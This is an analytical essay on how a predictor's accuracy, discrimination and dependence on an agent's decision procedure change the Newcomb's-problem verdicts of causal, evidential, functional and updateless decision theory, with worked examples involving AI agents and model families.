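# How a predictor's accuracy changes the verdicts of functional and updateless decision theory for AI agents

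## Newcomb's problem, four decision theories and three meanings of accuracy

Decision theory studies how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose between its options. Its main rules agree in everyday cases, where an act matters only through its effects. They disagree when the agent faces a predictor, which is anyone or anything that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. A lender who turns down an applicant because she expects him to default is a predictor in this sense.

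People predict one another from reputation and past conduct, but developers can also copy an AI agent's code, run it on a test case and inspect what happens inside. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, observe that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. They add that programmers who regularly act on predictions of a system's behaviour are likely to put it in the kind of problem on which decision theorists disagree. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, include users, institutions and other AI agents among the predictors, and give the example of human drivers who anticipate how a self-driving car will behave. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, assumes that the agent's surroundings do not react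 to its policy, or general rule for acting. That assumption fails once others anticipate the policy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, had already argued that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires a better account of rational choice than the standard ones.

Real forecasts are rarely perfect, so it matters how accurate a forecast must be before it should change what the agent does. The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

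### The puzzle

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast what the agent will do. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all of this and must choose between taking only the opaque box, called one-boxing, and taking both, called two-boxing.

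The case for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who does it leaves with $1 million, while nearly everyone who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000. The case for two-boxing is that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. Philosophers call this a dominance argument because two-boxing does better in both cases. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) has a version that makes the argument hard to dismiss. The boxes have glass backs, and your wife, who is sitting behind them and can see what is in each, wants you to take both no matter what she sees.

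People have never agreed on how to answer Newcomb's problem. Martin Gardner described it in *Scientific American* in 1973, and Nozick read the readers' letters for a follow-up column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the problem, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Five proposed ways to cheat, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four thought no such predictor could exist.

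### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. In symbols, it picks the act *a* that maximises

E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

where V is the value of the outcome and x is whatever the agent has observed. The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It stands for reaching in from outside and setting a variable by hand: everything causally downstream of that variable changes to match, and everything else stays put. The prediction is not downstream of the act. So let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of p, and the predictor's accuracy never enters the comparison. A CDT agent two-boxes against a coin-tosser and against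 a near-infallible predictor alike. Against the latter it usually goes home with $1,000.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces the intervention with ordinary conditional probability. The agent chooses the act that gives the best expected outcome conditional on its choosing that act:

E[ V | Act = a, Obs = x ]

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditional on one-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.99, and the expected sum is $990,000. Conditional on two-boxing, the box is full with probability 0.01, and the expected sum is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so the EDT agent takes one box.

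The probabilities in both formulas are the agent's own. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) criticizes decision theorists for calling these probabilities subjective while using notation that does not distinguish them from objective ones. He adds a separate variable for the agent's model of the world. The distinction matters because the success rate an outsider observes for a predictor can differ considerably from the agent's estimate of the predictor's accuracy in its own case.

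The smoking lesion problem shows a well-known weakness of EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people like smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer. An EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains anyway, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Most people find that absurd, since abstaining doesn't remove a lesion. A CDT agent smokes. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who notices her own craving already has that evidence, so smoking adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the example is contrived and recommend that philosophers drop it. But it poses the problem they set out to solve, which is how an agent could sensibly both one-box and smoke.

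### Functional decision theory

Their answer depends on the predictor having built some representation of how the agent decides, which the lesion lacks. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048, will show the same number although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence, which means that two processes vary together because both compute, or represent, the same function. Two calculators that both happen to be pink are merely correlated, because if the owner of one had bought a green model, the other would still be pink.

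Functional decision theory (FDT) is CDT with this wider notion of dependence in place of causation. The agent chooses the output that would be best if every process that computes or models its decision procedure reflected that output:

E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution and G is a graph of dependencies, including logical ones. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act while the prediction stays fixed, whereas an FDT agent imagines changing the output of the function it is running, which changes both the act and the prediction. With the 99% predictor, the expected payoffs are the same as for EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the FDT agent one-boxes. In the lesion case, the lesion contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so the chance of cancer does not change and the FDT agent smokes.

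Causal decision theorists such as James Joyce accept that two-boxers end up poorer, but answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. They argue from dominance that the two-boxer could not have got more out of the boxes in front of her. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison holds the prediction fixed while the decision changes, which is like asking what a working calculator would have shown if it had got the sum wrong. They also deny that the predictor penalises anyone's way of thinking, since the million goes to whoever predictably takes one box, for whatever reason. Neither side can refute the other without relying on its own account of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, and the two sides disagree about that account.

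FDT requires the agent to reason about logical counterfactuals, in which a fixed computation gives an output that it does not in fact give. These situations are logically impossible, because a function that returns "one-box" on a given input does so of logical necessity. No one has a satisfactory general theory of such counterfactuals. The formula above works only if somebody supplies the graph G, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in their programme.

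### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009, in a post called *Towards a New Decision Theory*. According to the entry on the theory at the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, the best agent is the one with the best policy as its prior beliefs estimate it. A policy, written π, is a complete map from observations to acts. The agent picks the π that maximises

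E[ V | policy = π ]

with the expectation taken over its prior beliefs, then looks up what π prescribes for the observation it has actually made, and does that. Nothing it later observes leads it to reconsider the policy. In the original Newcomb problem there is nothing informative to observe, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act, and against the 99% predictor the UDT agent one-boxes for $990,000 in expectation.

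Observations matter when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will take only the second. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes, because doing so then gets them $1,000 more. A UDT agent compares the expected values of policies before it sees the boxes. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking only the second box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The UDT agent therefore takes only the second box, even when it can see the million. The required accuracy is about 0.50025, slightly lower than in the standard problem, because a one-boxer still gets $1,000 when the predictor misjudges it.

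An FDT agent reaches the same choice but treats what it sees somewhat differently. It uses the observation to determine which variable to intervene on, but does not condition on it either. After seeing a full box, it asks what would follow if its procedure returned "one-box" on the input "full". If the procedure returned "two-box" on that input instead, the agent reasons, it would probably have seen an empty box.

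The two methods can still diverge, and Dai found the reason in the first version of his own theory. In the Alignment Forum's example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result, and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if its answer differs from the one a simulation of it gives for the other side of the coin. The agent does best by choosing $20 on both heads and tails. But an agent that optimises each answer separately may expect that it would choose $10 on tails. Then $10 is its best answer on heads, and the same reasoning leads it to choose $10 on tails. Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses both answers at once and always takes the $20. The FDT formula above has the same problem as Dai's first version, because intervening on the output for heads doesn't change the output for tails. Yudkowsky and Soares write in a footnote that their preferred version also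 chooses among whole policies, and that as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in dilemmas with several agents.

When FDT and UDT both choose policies, they differ mostly in how the agent should imagine a different output. FDT as published performs surgery on a graph, while Dai prefers to condition on the output as one would on evidence, using a probability distribution that represents uncertainty about logical facts. But Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential variant of FDT, and *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* treats "UDT/FDT" as one theory with two formulations, then defends the one that conditions. A contributor to the online thread *Let's discuss functional decision theory* quotes a description of FDT as a generalisation of Dai's theory, and remarks that many variants of UDT need logical counterfactuals that nobody knows how to make work reliably.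 Both names therefore cover a family of rules, and for some predictors the verdict depends on which rule in the family is used.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

Write M for the prize in the opaque box, K for the visible prize, and R for the hit rate, the probability that the prediction is correct, taken for now as equal for both choices. Conditional on one-boxing, the agent expects R × M. Conditional on two-boxing, it gets K for certain and M as well if the predictor has erred, which comes to K + (1 − R) × M. One-boxing is better when

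R × M > K + (1 − R) × M

2R × M > M + K

R > 1/2 + K/(2M)

At the usual stakes, K/M is one thousandth and the accuracy threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin flip is enough. If the prize in the opaque box is only ten times the visible one, the threshold rises to 0.55.

Aryal and colleagues checked the second figure with a simulated agent. They put $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, and let the agent choose its probability p of one-boxing. Their predictor, with hit rate R, reads that policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2R − 1) + (1 − R). The agent's expected reward is therefore linear in p, with slope 20R − 11, so it should always two-box below R = 0.55 and always one-box above it. At exactly 0.55, every value of p gives the same expected reward. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent switched at the calculated threshold.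 Because the agent was given the payoffs and the hit rate in advance, the experiment confirms that such an agent can plan correctly around a predictor, but not that it could discover the predictor for itself.

The derivation also assumes that utility is linear in money, as Nozick pointed out when he reviewed the letters. If a million is worth only ten times as much as a thousand to someone, and a further thousand on top of the million adds almost nothing, then one-boxing is better for that person when 10R > R + 10(1 − R), so the cutoff is 10/19, or about 0.53.

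Nozick did not believe that people would follow this arithmetic down to the threshold. In 1969 he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability only 0.6, and he called near-certainty crucial to the problem. Yet at 0.6 the conditional expectations clearly favor one box, at $600,000 against $401,000 for two. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was mistaken and expects that many people would take one box at 0.6, although Neal himself would take both in every case he regards as realistic. He observes that philosophers routinely discuss the problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and that a published argument for one-boxing at 95% would apply equally well at 51%.

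Neal offers no survey, but Nozick reported in Gardner's column in 1974 that many of the one-boxers had done the calculation and would take one box at any accuracy from 0.5005 up. People who write to a puzzle column are not a representative sample, and none of them had money at stake. But the 1969 claim was about each of us, so a modest number of letters is enough to refute it.

Nozick's instinct still has some merit. Neal notes that if a predictor is right 90% of the time, you may suspect that you belong to an unusual minority for whom its record isn't a guide, but that this suspicion is much harder to maintain at 99.99%. The calculation applies only if nothing the agent knows about itself changes its estimate that the predictor will be right, given either choice, and a hit rate alone doesn't guarantee this.

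### Hit rate, discrimination and dependence

In a population of 1,000 AI agents where 980 one-box and 20 two-box, a predictor that forecasts "one-box" for every agent without examining them is 98% accurate. Because it also fills every box, the one-boxers collect $1,000,000 each and the two-boxers $1,001,000, so even an EDT agent who knew how this predictor worked would take both. Slate similarly pointed out that because *Scientific American*'s readers favoured one box by five to two, an ordinary being could predict their choices with more than 70% accuracy by always giving the same answer.

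This predictor has a high overall hit rate and no ability to tell agents apart. The philosopher Isaac Levi noticed in 1975 that a high overall score need not mean a high score for each choice, and he concluded that the problem as usually stated has no determinate solution. Neal prefers to build the equal rates into the statement of the problem. For AI agents it is more useful to measure the second quality directly. Let a be the probability that the predictor gives the favourable treatment (here, a full box) to an agent that will do the rewarded act, and b the probability that it gives the same treatment to an agent that will not. The difference a − b is the predictor's discrimination. One-boxing is worth a × M and two-boxing b × M + K, so by EDT's reckoning one-boxing is better when

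a − b > K/M

which at the usual stakes means a discrimination above 0.001. When the hit rate is equal for both choices, a is R and b is 1 − R, the discrimination is 2R − 1, and the earlier threshold comes back. The constant predictor has a = b = 1 and a discrimination of zero.

Discrimination still leaves open why the forecast and the choice go together, and for FDT that is decisive. Call dependence, q, the probability that the prediction follows from the agent's own decision procedure and would have differed had that procedure's output differed. In the remaining cases the box is full with some probability f, whatever the procedure returns. An FDT agent then values one-boxing at [q + (1 − q) × f] × M and two-boxing at (1 − q) × f × M + K. The terms in f cancel, and one-boxing is better when

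q > K/M

By this measure, the 99% accurate predictor in the FDT paper has a dependence of 0.98. It tracks the agent's procedure 98% of the time and is right by chance in half of the remaining cases.

Two more predictors for the same 1,000 agents show how much the measures can differ. The first tries to work out from each agent's code what the agent will do. It succeeds 20% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, so it is right in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of cases for either kind of agent. The second ignores the code and predicts from the name of the company that built the agent. Suppose it is also right 60% of the time for either kind.

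| Predictor | Hit rate | a | b | Discrimination (a − b) | Dependence (q) | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts "one-box" | 98% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | takes both | takes both |
| Reads the code, often fails | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | takes one | takes one |
| Goes by the builder's name | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | takes one | takes both |

A CDT agent takes both boxes in every row. The predictor with by far the best score gives no agent a reason to take only one box. The two predictors with the same score differ only in the last measure, and EDT and FDT disagree about the one that predicts from the builder's name. The EDT agent takes one box, unless it knows something about itself that makes the 60% a poor guide to its own case. The FDT agent takes both, because the builder's name would have been the same whatever the agent's procedure returned. A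 UDT agent's choice in that row depends on the formulation. With logical counterfactuals it takes both boxes, as FDT does, while a version that conditions on its own output may count any correlation in its prior beliefs.

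## A predictor that goes by statistics, improved by degrees

A predictor that goes by the builder's name sorts agents into groups and relies on how each group has behaved, without looking at how an individual agent decides. Neal worked out how accurate such a predictor can be and what the people facing it should believe. In his main numerical example, 80% of participants belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. Among 1,000 participants, the large group has 40 one-boxers and 760 two-boxers, and the small group has 110 and 90.

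### Why the predictor must randomise

The obvious rule is to forecast what most members of a group do, which means two-boxing for the large group and one-boxing for the small one. This rule is right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers, or 73.3%, and about 760 of the 850 two-boxers, or 89.4%. But Neal's statement of Newcomb's problem requires the same hit rate for both choices, and no rule that gives every member of a group the same forecast achieves that here. The predictor has to give up some accuracy on two-boxers to gain some on one-boxers. It can do so by forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random fraction p of the large group. The two hit rates are equal when

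(110 + 40p) / 150 = 760(1 − p) / 850

which gives p = 0.139 and a hit rate of 0.770. No other way of equalising the two rates does better.

Randomising makes the predictor worse by other measures. Its overall accuracy falls from 87% to 77%, below the 85% it would score by always forecasting two-boxing. Its discrimination falls from 0.63 to 0.54, but an EDT agent would one-box against either version, since both values are far above the 0.001 at which its choice changes. Equal hit rates are convenient because a single number can then describe the predictor.

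Requiring the same hit rate for one-boxers and two-boxers can also lead to strange forecasts. In another of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside that group does. The highest rate the predictor can reach for both is 0.941. To reach it, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 94% of the group, although 60% of its members take both boxes. Nearly all of those two-boxers leave with $1,001,000.

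The predictor also needs to know the rates, and people's answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what they would do with a million dollars at stake. Neal's imagined predictor therefore lies to a sample of people, telling them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a certain hit rate. It records what they do and checks whether groups that behave this way would really have allowed that hit rate. If not, it repeats the test on a new sample with a lower figure, because people may choose differently when they hear a different figure. A developer could do the same with AI agents much more cheaply, provided the agents could not tell the test from a real Newcomb problem.

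There is some evidence that this kind of prediction would work on people. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and 65% of the participants took one box. Neal reports that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Shafir and Tversky chose the rule after seeing the 40 choices, so it would probably do worse on new participants. But its accuracy would have to fall almost to chance before an EDT agent stopped one-boxing at Newcomb's usual stakes.

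### What the agent knows about its own group

An EDT agent one-boxes against the group-based predictor because its choice is evidence about which group it is in. Suppose the agent knows the figures in the main example but not which group it is in. Of the 150 one-boxers, 110 are in the small group, so if the agent takes one box, it should think it 73% likely that it is in that group, where the opaque box is always full. If it takes both boxes, that probability is 90/850, or 11%. After allowing for the 13.9% chance of a full box in the large group, the agent expects a full box with probability 77% if it takes one box and 23% if it takes both. The expected value is therefore $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

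This reasoning fails once the agent learns its group and how the predictor treats that group. In the small group the box is full whatever the agent does, so it gets $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. In the large group the box is full with probability 0.139 whatever the agent does, so it expects $139,000 from taking one box and $140,000 from taking both. The agent's choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so even an EDT agent takes both. Neal concludes that an agent with this much knowledge does not face Newcomb's problem.

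He finds the same flaw in a 2019 story by the philosophers Viger, Hefer and Viger. In a game show, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty, and the story makes fun of her for it. But she knows that philosophy graduate students nearly always take both, so she can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty and that one-boxing would leave her with nothing.

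A UDT agent that conditions on its own policy may behave differently, because it chooses the policy from its prior beliefs, before it takes its group into account. If those beliefs link one-boxing policies to the small group as strongly as the population figures do, the agent one-boxes even after it learns its group, knowingly giving up $1,000.

Neal also considers a participant who knows her group and the sizes of both groups, but not how often either group one-boxes. Her own choice is evidence about her group's rate, and so about what the predictor predicts for its members. One choice can be strong evidence, because a high hit rate is possible only if the groups behave very differently. Suppose she began by thinking every rate equally likely and then learned that the predictor's hit rate is 0.7. If the groups are the same size, she should think it exactly 70% likely that the predictor is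 right about her, whichever choice she makes. If their shares are 80% and 20%, the probability is about 72% for a member of the large group and 63% for a member of the small one.

More lopsided prior beliefs can weaken the evidence considerably. In Neal's most extreme example, the participant should think the predictor 77% likely to be right if she takes one box and only 29% likely if she takes both. So the opaque box is 77% likely to be full if she takes one box and 71% likely if she takes both, a discrimination of about 0.06. EDT still recommends one box at the usual stakes, but it would recommend two if the opaque prize were only ten times the visible one.

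### A rival that knows only the model family

For an AI agent, an obvious group is its model family, the set of related models that one developer has built. Suppose a rival company's system fills the boxes. It can tell from an agent's writing style which of two model families the agent belongs to, but it can learn nothing else about the agent. It has records of how agents from each family have chosen. Let the families have the sizes and one-boxing rates of Neal's main example. Agents within a family choose differently because their operators have given them different instructions and further training. The agent facing the boxes does not know which family it belongs to, because its operator has withheld this information.

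An EDT agent in this position expects $770,000 from one-boxing and $231,000 from two-boxing, as calculated above, so it takes one box. An FDT agent asks what would change if its procedure returned a different answer. On the usual reading, neither the rival's records nor the agent's style of writing would change, so the box is equally likely to be full either way. That probability, averaged over the two families, is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.139, or about 0.31. One-boxing is therefore worth $311,000 and two-boxing $312,000, so the FDT agent takes both boxes.

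This is slightly awkward for FDT's supporters, who criticize CDT because two-boxers end up poorer. Here, too, one-boxers leave with an average of $770,000 and two-boxers with $231,000. An FDT agent has to reply, as a causal decision theorist would, that the two-boxers are poorer because most of them come from the family that the rival distrusts, and that each would have left with $1,000 less by taking one box. In this case a developer could test that reply by instructing agents at random within each family to take one box or both. Those that took both would come out $1,000 ahead on average.

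Model families differ from nationalities, though, because agents built on the same model may use much the same decision procedure. The rival's records would then include choices made by that procedure, and those choices would have been different if the procedure had chosen differently. Whether this would change the forecast depends on how the rival uses the records. Suppose that a tenth of a family's recorded choices came from the agent's own procedure, and that the rival forecasts whatever most of the family did. In a family where 55% one-box, switching that tenth to two-boxing would lower the rate to 45% and reverse the forecast. In a family where 5% one-box, switching that tenth to one-boxing would raise the rate to only 15%, and the forecast would stay the same. An FDT agent that knew these figures would therefore one-box if it came from the first family and two-box if it came from the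 second.

### The Scots and the English

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) turns cases like these into a general objection. The predictor might know only whether you are Scottish or English, and that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might know how you have acted before. Or it might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that you will struggle to resist your favourite colour. The predictor doesn't run your decision procedure, or anything like it, in any of these cases. Yet it can do better than chance, and at Newcomb's stakes even slightly better than chance is enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. Most ways of predicting people are of this sort, so MacAskill argues that FDT two-boxes in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory.

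Past conduct is a weaker example than the others because an agent's earlier choices came from its own procedure. If the agent faced the same problem then as now, a different answer now would mean that it had also answered differently then. A predictor that relies on such a record therefore depends on the procedure to some degree. Nationality is a better example because the agent's procedure doesn't produce it.

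MacAskill credits the AI researcher Abram Demski with the reply that FDT's supporters could accept two-boxing in these cases. MacAskill answers that the theory would then lose much of its motivation, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation. That is true of the argument from expected winnings, which EDT also uses. But Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an agent that would both one-box and smoke in the lesion problem, and nationality resembles the lesion. Each is a fact about the agent that correlates with its choice but contains no model of how it chooses. An agent that took one box because Scots do would, by the same reasoning, give up smoking because of the lesion. The two-boxing verdict therefore follows from a distinction FDT already rests on.

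Accepting the verdict means giving up the view that one-boxing is obviously right at every hit rate above 0.5005. FDT recommends one-boxing in only some of those cases, and how many depends on who is predicting whom. MacAskill's "vast majority" is plausible for people, who mostly judge one another by background and reputation, but less plausible for AI agents, whose developers can run and inspect them.

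There can also be an ordinary causal reason to take one box. If Scots notice that predictors expect them to one-box and start taking both, they will each collect $1,001,000 until the predictors update their statistics, after which Scots will find the opaque box empty. An agent that cares about what later members of its group receive should count this loss, and a CDT agent would too. Newcomb's problem excludes this reason by stipulating that only the present episode matters, but a developer whose agents deal with the same rivals every day has to consider it.

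### Adding some knowledge of the procedure

Even when only the present episode matters, an FDT agent takes one box if q, how much the forecast depends on the agent's procedure, exceeds K/M. At the usual stakes, K/M is 0.001.

A predictor that simulates the agent's procedure with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin needs a q of 0.54 to reach a hit rate of 0.77. The predictor that goes by model family has the same hit rate with a q of zero. Against the simulator, an FDT agent values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000, as an EDT agent does. It should therefore take one box, even though the simulator is no more accurate than the family-based predictor. By the FDT agent's own calculation, mistaking the simulator for the family-based predictor costs it $539,000 in expectation, while the opposite mistake costs only $1,000.

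The family-based rival can also improve gradually. Suppose that with probability q it works out the choice from the agent's code, and otherwise uses the family statistics. Its hit rate is then q + 0.77(1 − q). The table shows the value of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing under each theory as q rises.

| Dependence (q) | Hit rate | Advantage of one-boxing, EDT | Advantage of one-boxing, FDT | FDT agent |
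|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7700 | $539,000 | −$1,000 | takes both |
| 0.0005 | 0.7701 | $539,230 | −$500 | takes both |
| 0.001 | 0.7702 | $539,460 | $0 | indifferent |
| 0.002 | 0.7705 | $539,920 | $1,000 | takes one |
| 0.1 | 0.7930 | $585,000 | $99,000 | takes one |
| 1 | 1.0000 | $999,000 | $999,000 | takes one |

The EDT agent takes one box in every row, and a CDT agent would take both. The FDT agent's choice changes as the hit rate rises from 0.7700 to 0.7705, a difference too small to notice in the predictor's record.

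### Does the verdict jump at an arbitrary point?

MacAskill thinks that a switch of this kind counts against FDT. He imagines a physical process, like the lesion, that both inclines people to one-box and causes money to be in the box. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends two-boxing. He then adds an agent who looks at the process, sees that it will make someone one-box, and puts the money in. FDT's supporters would presumably now recommend one-boxing, but it seems arbitrary for the recommendation to depend on whether the influence passes through an agent. He also imagines making the process itself gradually more complicated until it resembles a full predictor. At some point a tiny physical change must reverse FDT's verdict, which he finds very implausible.

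A predictor that observes the intermediary process, and knows that people with it tend to one-box, is doing the same thing as the family-based rival. Its forecast would have been the same whatever the agent's decision procedure had returned, so q is zero and FDT recommends taking both boxes, with or without the intermediary. The verdict changes only if the process is part of the decision procedure, in which case observing it amounts to reading the agent's code.

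The gradual sequence is harder. Any theory that compares expected values switches its verdict somewhere, so a switch is not in itself a fault. An EDT agent switches at a hit rate of 0.5005, where the two choices are worth the same and a small error costs almost nothing. The table shows that FDT behaves the same way if q rises gradually. But suppose that dependence is all or nothing, and that a forecaster stays right 77% of the time while its workings change step by step from group statistics to a crude simulation. If the forecaster suddenly begins to count as a representation of the agent's procedure, q goes from 0 to 0.54 in one step and the advantage of one-boxing goes from −$1,000 to $539,000, although almost nothing about the forecaster has changed.

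MacAskill also doubts that any fact could determine where that step is. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. The foreign calculator is physically the same either way, so he concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm it runs until someone interprets its inputs and outputs. The same would be true of a predictor's simulation, so FDT's recommendation would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

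### Pragmatic FDT

In a pragmatic version of FDT from 2026, the agent needs only a usable translation between its own decision process and something else in the world, without settling whether the two are really the same process. The calculators meet this requirement because anyone who knows about the minus sign can work out one display from the other. The agent then decides in four steps.

1. It works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth in expectation.
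2. It looks for processes that probably match its own decision process, using the tests that people already use to compare programs. It can check whether the code is the same, for example, or search for an input on which the two processes give different answers.
3. For each candidate it finds the policy with the highest expected value. It assumes that the other process responds in step with its own decision with a probability equal to its confidence in the match, and otherwise takes no notice of it.
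4. It adopts the best of these policies if that policy beats CDT's recommendation. If none does, it follows CDT.

The second step also addresses another of MacAskill's worries. Some part of the American economy might happen to have the same abstract structure as the agent's algorithm, and FDT would then treat the economy as depending on the agent's choice. The pragmatic agent can ignore such a coincidence unless someone can spell out the translation between the two and show how to benefit from it.

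Against a predictor that uses only nationality or model family, the agent finds no match and takes both boxes. Against a faithful simulator, it finds a clear match and takes only one box, unless it can tell whether it is inside the simulation. In Newcomb's problem, weighting by the agent's confidence c in the match gives the same threshold as before, so one-boxing is better when c exceeds K/M.

That threshold conflicts with one of the proposal's verdicts. Against a perceptive human who judges by instinct, the pragmatic agent usually takes both boxes. The reason given is that instinct follows another agent's reasoning only loosely. But at Newcomb's stakes, a 1% chance that the human has really read the agent's intention is ten times what the formula requires to justify taking only the opaque box. The verdict would make sense if the opaque prize were only a few times larger than the visible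 one.

Whether the weighting removes MacAskill's jump depends on what the agent is uncertain about. It may not know whether a rival has its code, or how often the rival's analysis succeeds. Evidence about such things usually changes its confidence gradually, and its choice switches where the two options are worth the same. In MacAskill's sequence, however, the agent could know every physical detail of the machine at every step and be unsure only whether the machine counts as a match. It could remove the jump in expected value by letting its confidence rise smoothly from 0 to 1 over the sequence, but no observation could show that its confidence halfway along should be 0.6 rather than 0.3. The weighting therefore moves the arbitrary choice into the estimate of q when the agent fully understands the machine.

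For AI agents, a developer can tie that estimate to something observable by varying the agent and checking whether the forecast changes too. The developer could take agents from both families and, before the rival examines them, train a random half to one-box and the rest to two-box, then compare how often each half finds a full box. A rival that goes by family would fill the box equally often for both halves, while the simulator with a q of 0.54 would produce a gap of 54 percentage points. If a machine becomes a better simulator in small steps, the gap should usually grow in small steps as well. Fixing a single bug might turn a useless simulation into a working one, but the resulting jump in the agent's verdict would not be arbitrary, because the machine's performance would have jumped too.

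Such a trial can settle the matter only when the stakes are fairly close. If 31% of the boxes are full and a gap must be at least twice its standard error to be convincing, about 170 agents in each half are enough to tell a q of 0.1 from zero. Telling 0.001 from zero would take about 1.7 million in each half. At Newcomb's usual stakes, an FDT agent should therefore take both boxes only if what it knows of the rival's methods puts its expected q below 0.001. If it sees even a 1% chance that a rival reputed to use only statistics has secretly run a faithful simulation of it, it should take one box. So in practice FDT would one-box against many of the predictors MacAskill has in mind, though his objection still applies to the example as he wrote it, where the predictor's method is known.

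### When a fixed program gives a different answer

The trial compares agents that run different programs, whereas an FDT agent considers what would follow if her own program gave an answer that it does not in fact give. Levinstein and Soares explain in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT assumes every implementation of the same function would then give that other answer too. The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* quotes a passage from the original FDT paper, according to which an FDT agent cannot just imagine that she runs another function. She has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function forecasts as if it had behaved like the other one.

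The value of q depends on what happens in that imagined situation, which is logically impossible for a deterministic program. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists the need for a theory of counterpossibles as one of FDT's main difficulties. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a full specification of FDT would also need a theory of algorithmic similarity, to cover predictors whose model of the agent is close but not exact.

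*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to show how hard it is to check such a claim. A customer sues a delivery robot that promised the shortest route and took an hour. The customer points to a route that should have taken 15 minutes, but the robot says it would have taken six hours. Nobody can check either claim against what happened, because the robot did not take that route. If the robot is deterministic, taking it was logically impossible. A program makes the same kind of claim when it takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and says it would have been empty anyway.

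MacAskill argues that the most natural way of imagining the impossible does not help FDT either. When he tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he gets either a world where mathematics as a whole is radically different, and the laws of nature with it, or one where every statement is true, because everything follows from a contradiction. Neither is a world that differs from ours only in what the box contains.

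The most sweeping criticism is in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (jessicata, 2026), which argues that FDT cannot be adequately formalised because it needs "computational logical counterfactuals", and these do not exist. Such a counterfactual supposes that a program gives a different output from its actual one, or that it halts when it actually runs for ever, or the reverse. The supposition can't simply be added to a consistent mathematical theory that can prove the output of any program that halts. If the program returns "two-box", the theory already proves this, so assuming that it returns "one-box" produces a contradiction, from which "the box is full" and "the box is empty" both follow. The original FDT paper describes the difficulty of working out logical dependencies as technical rather than philosophical. In jessicata's view it is also philosophical, and the search for computational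 logical counterfactuals is not a well-posed problem. The criticism covers only the formula in the FDT paper and does not address UDT or evidential variants.

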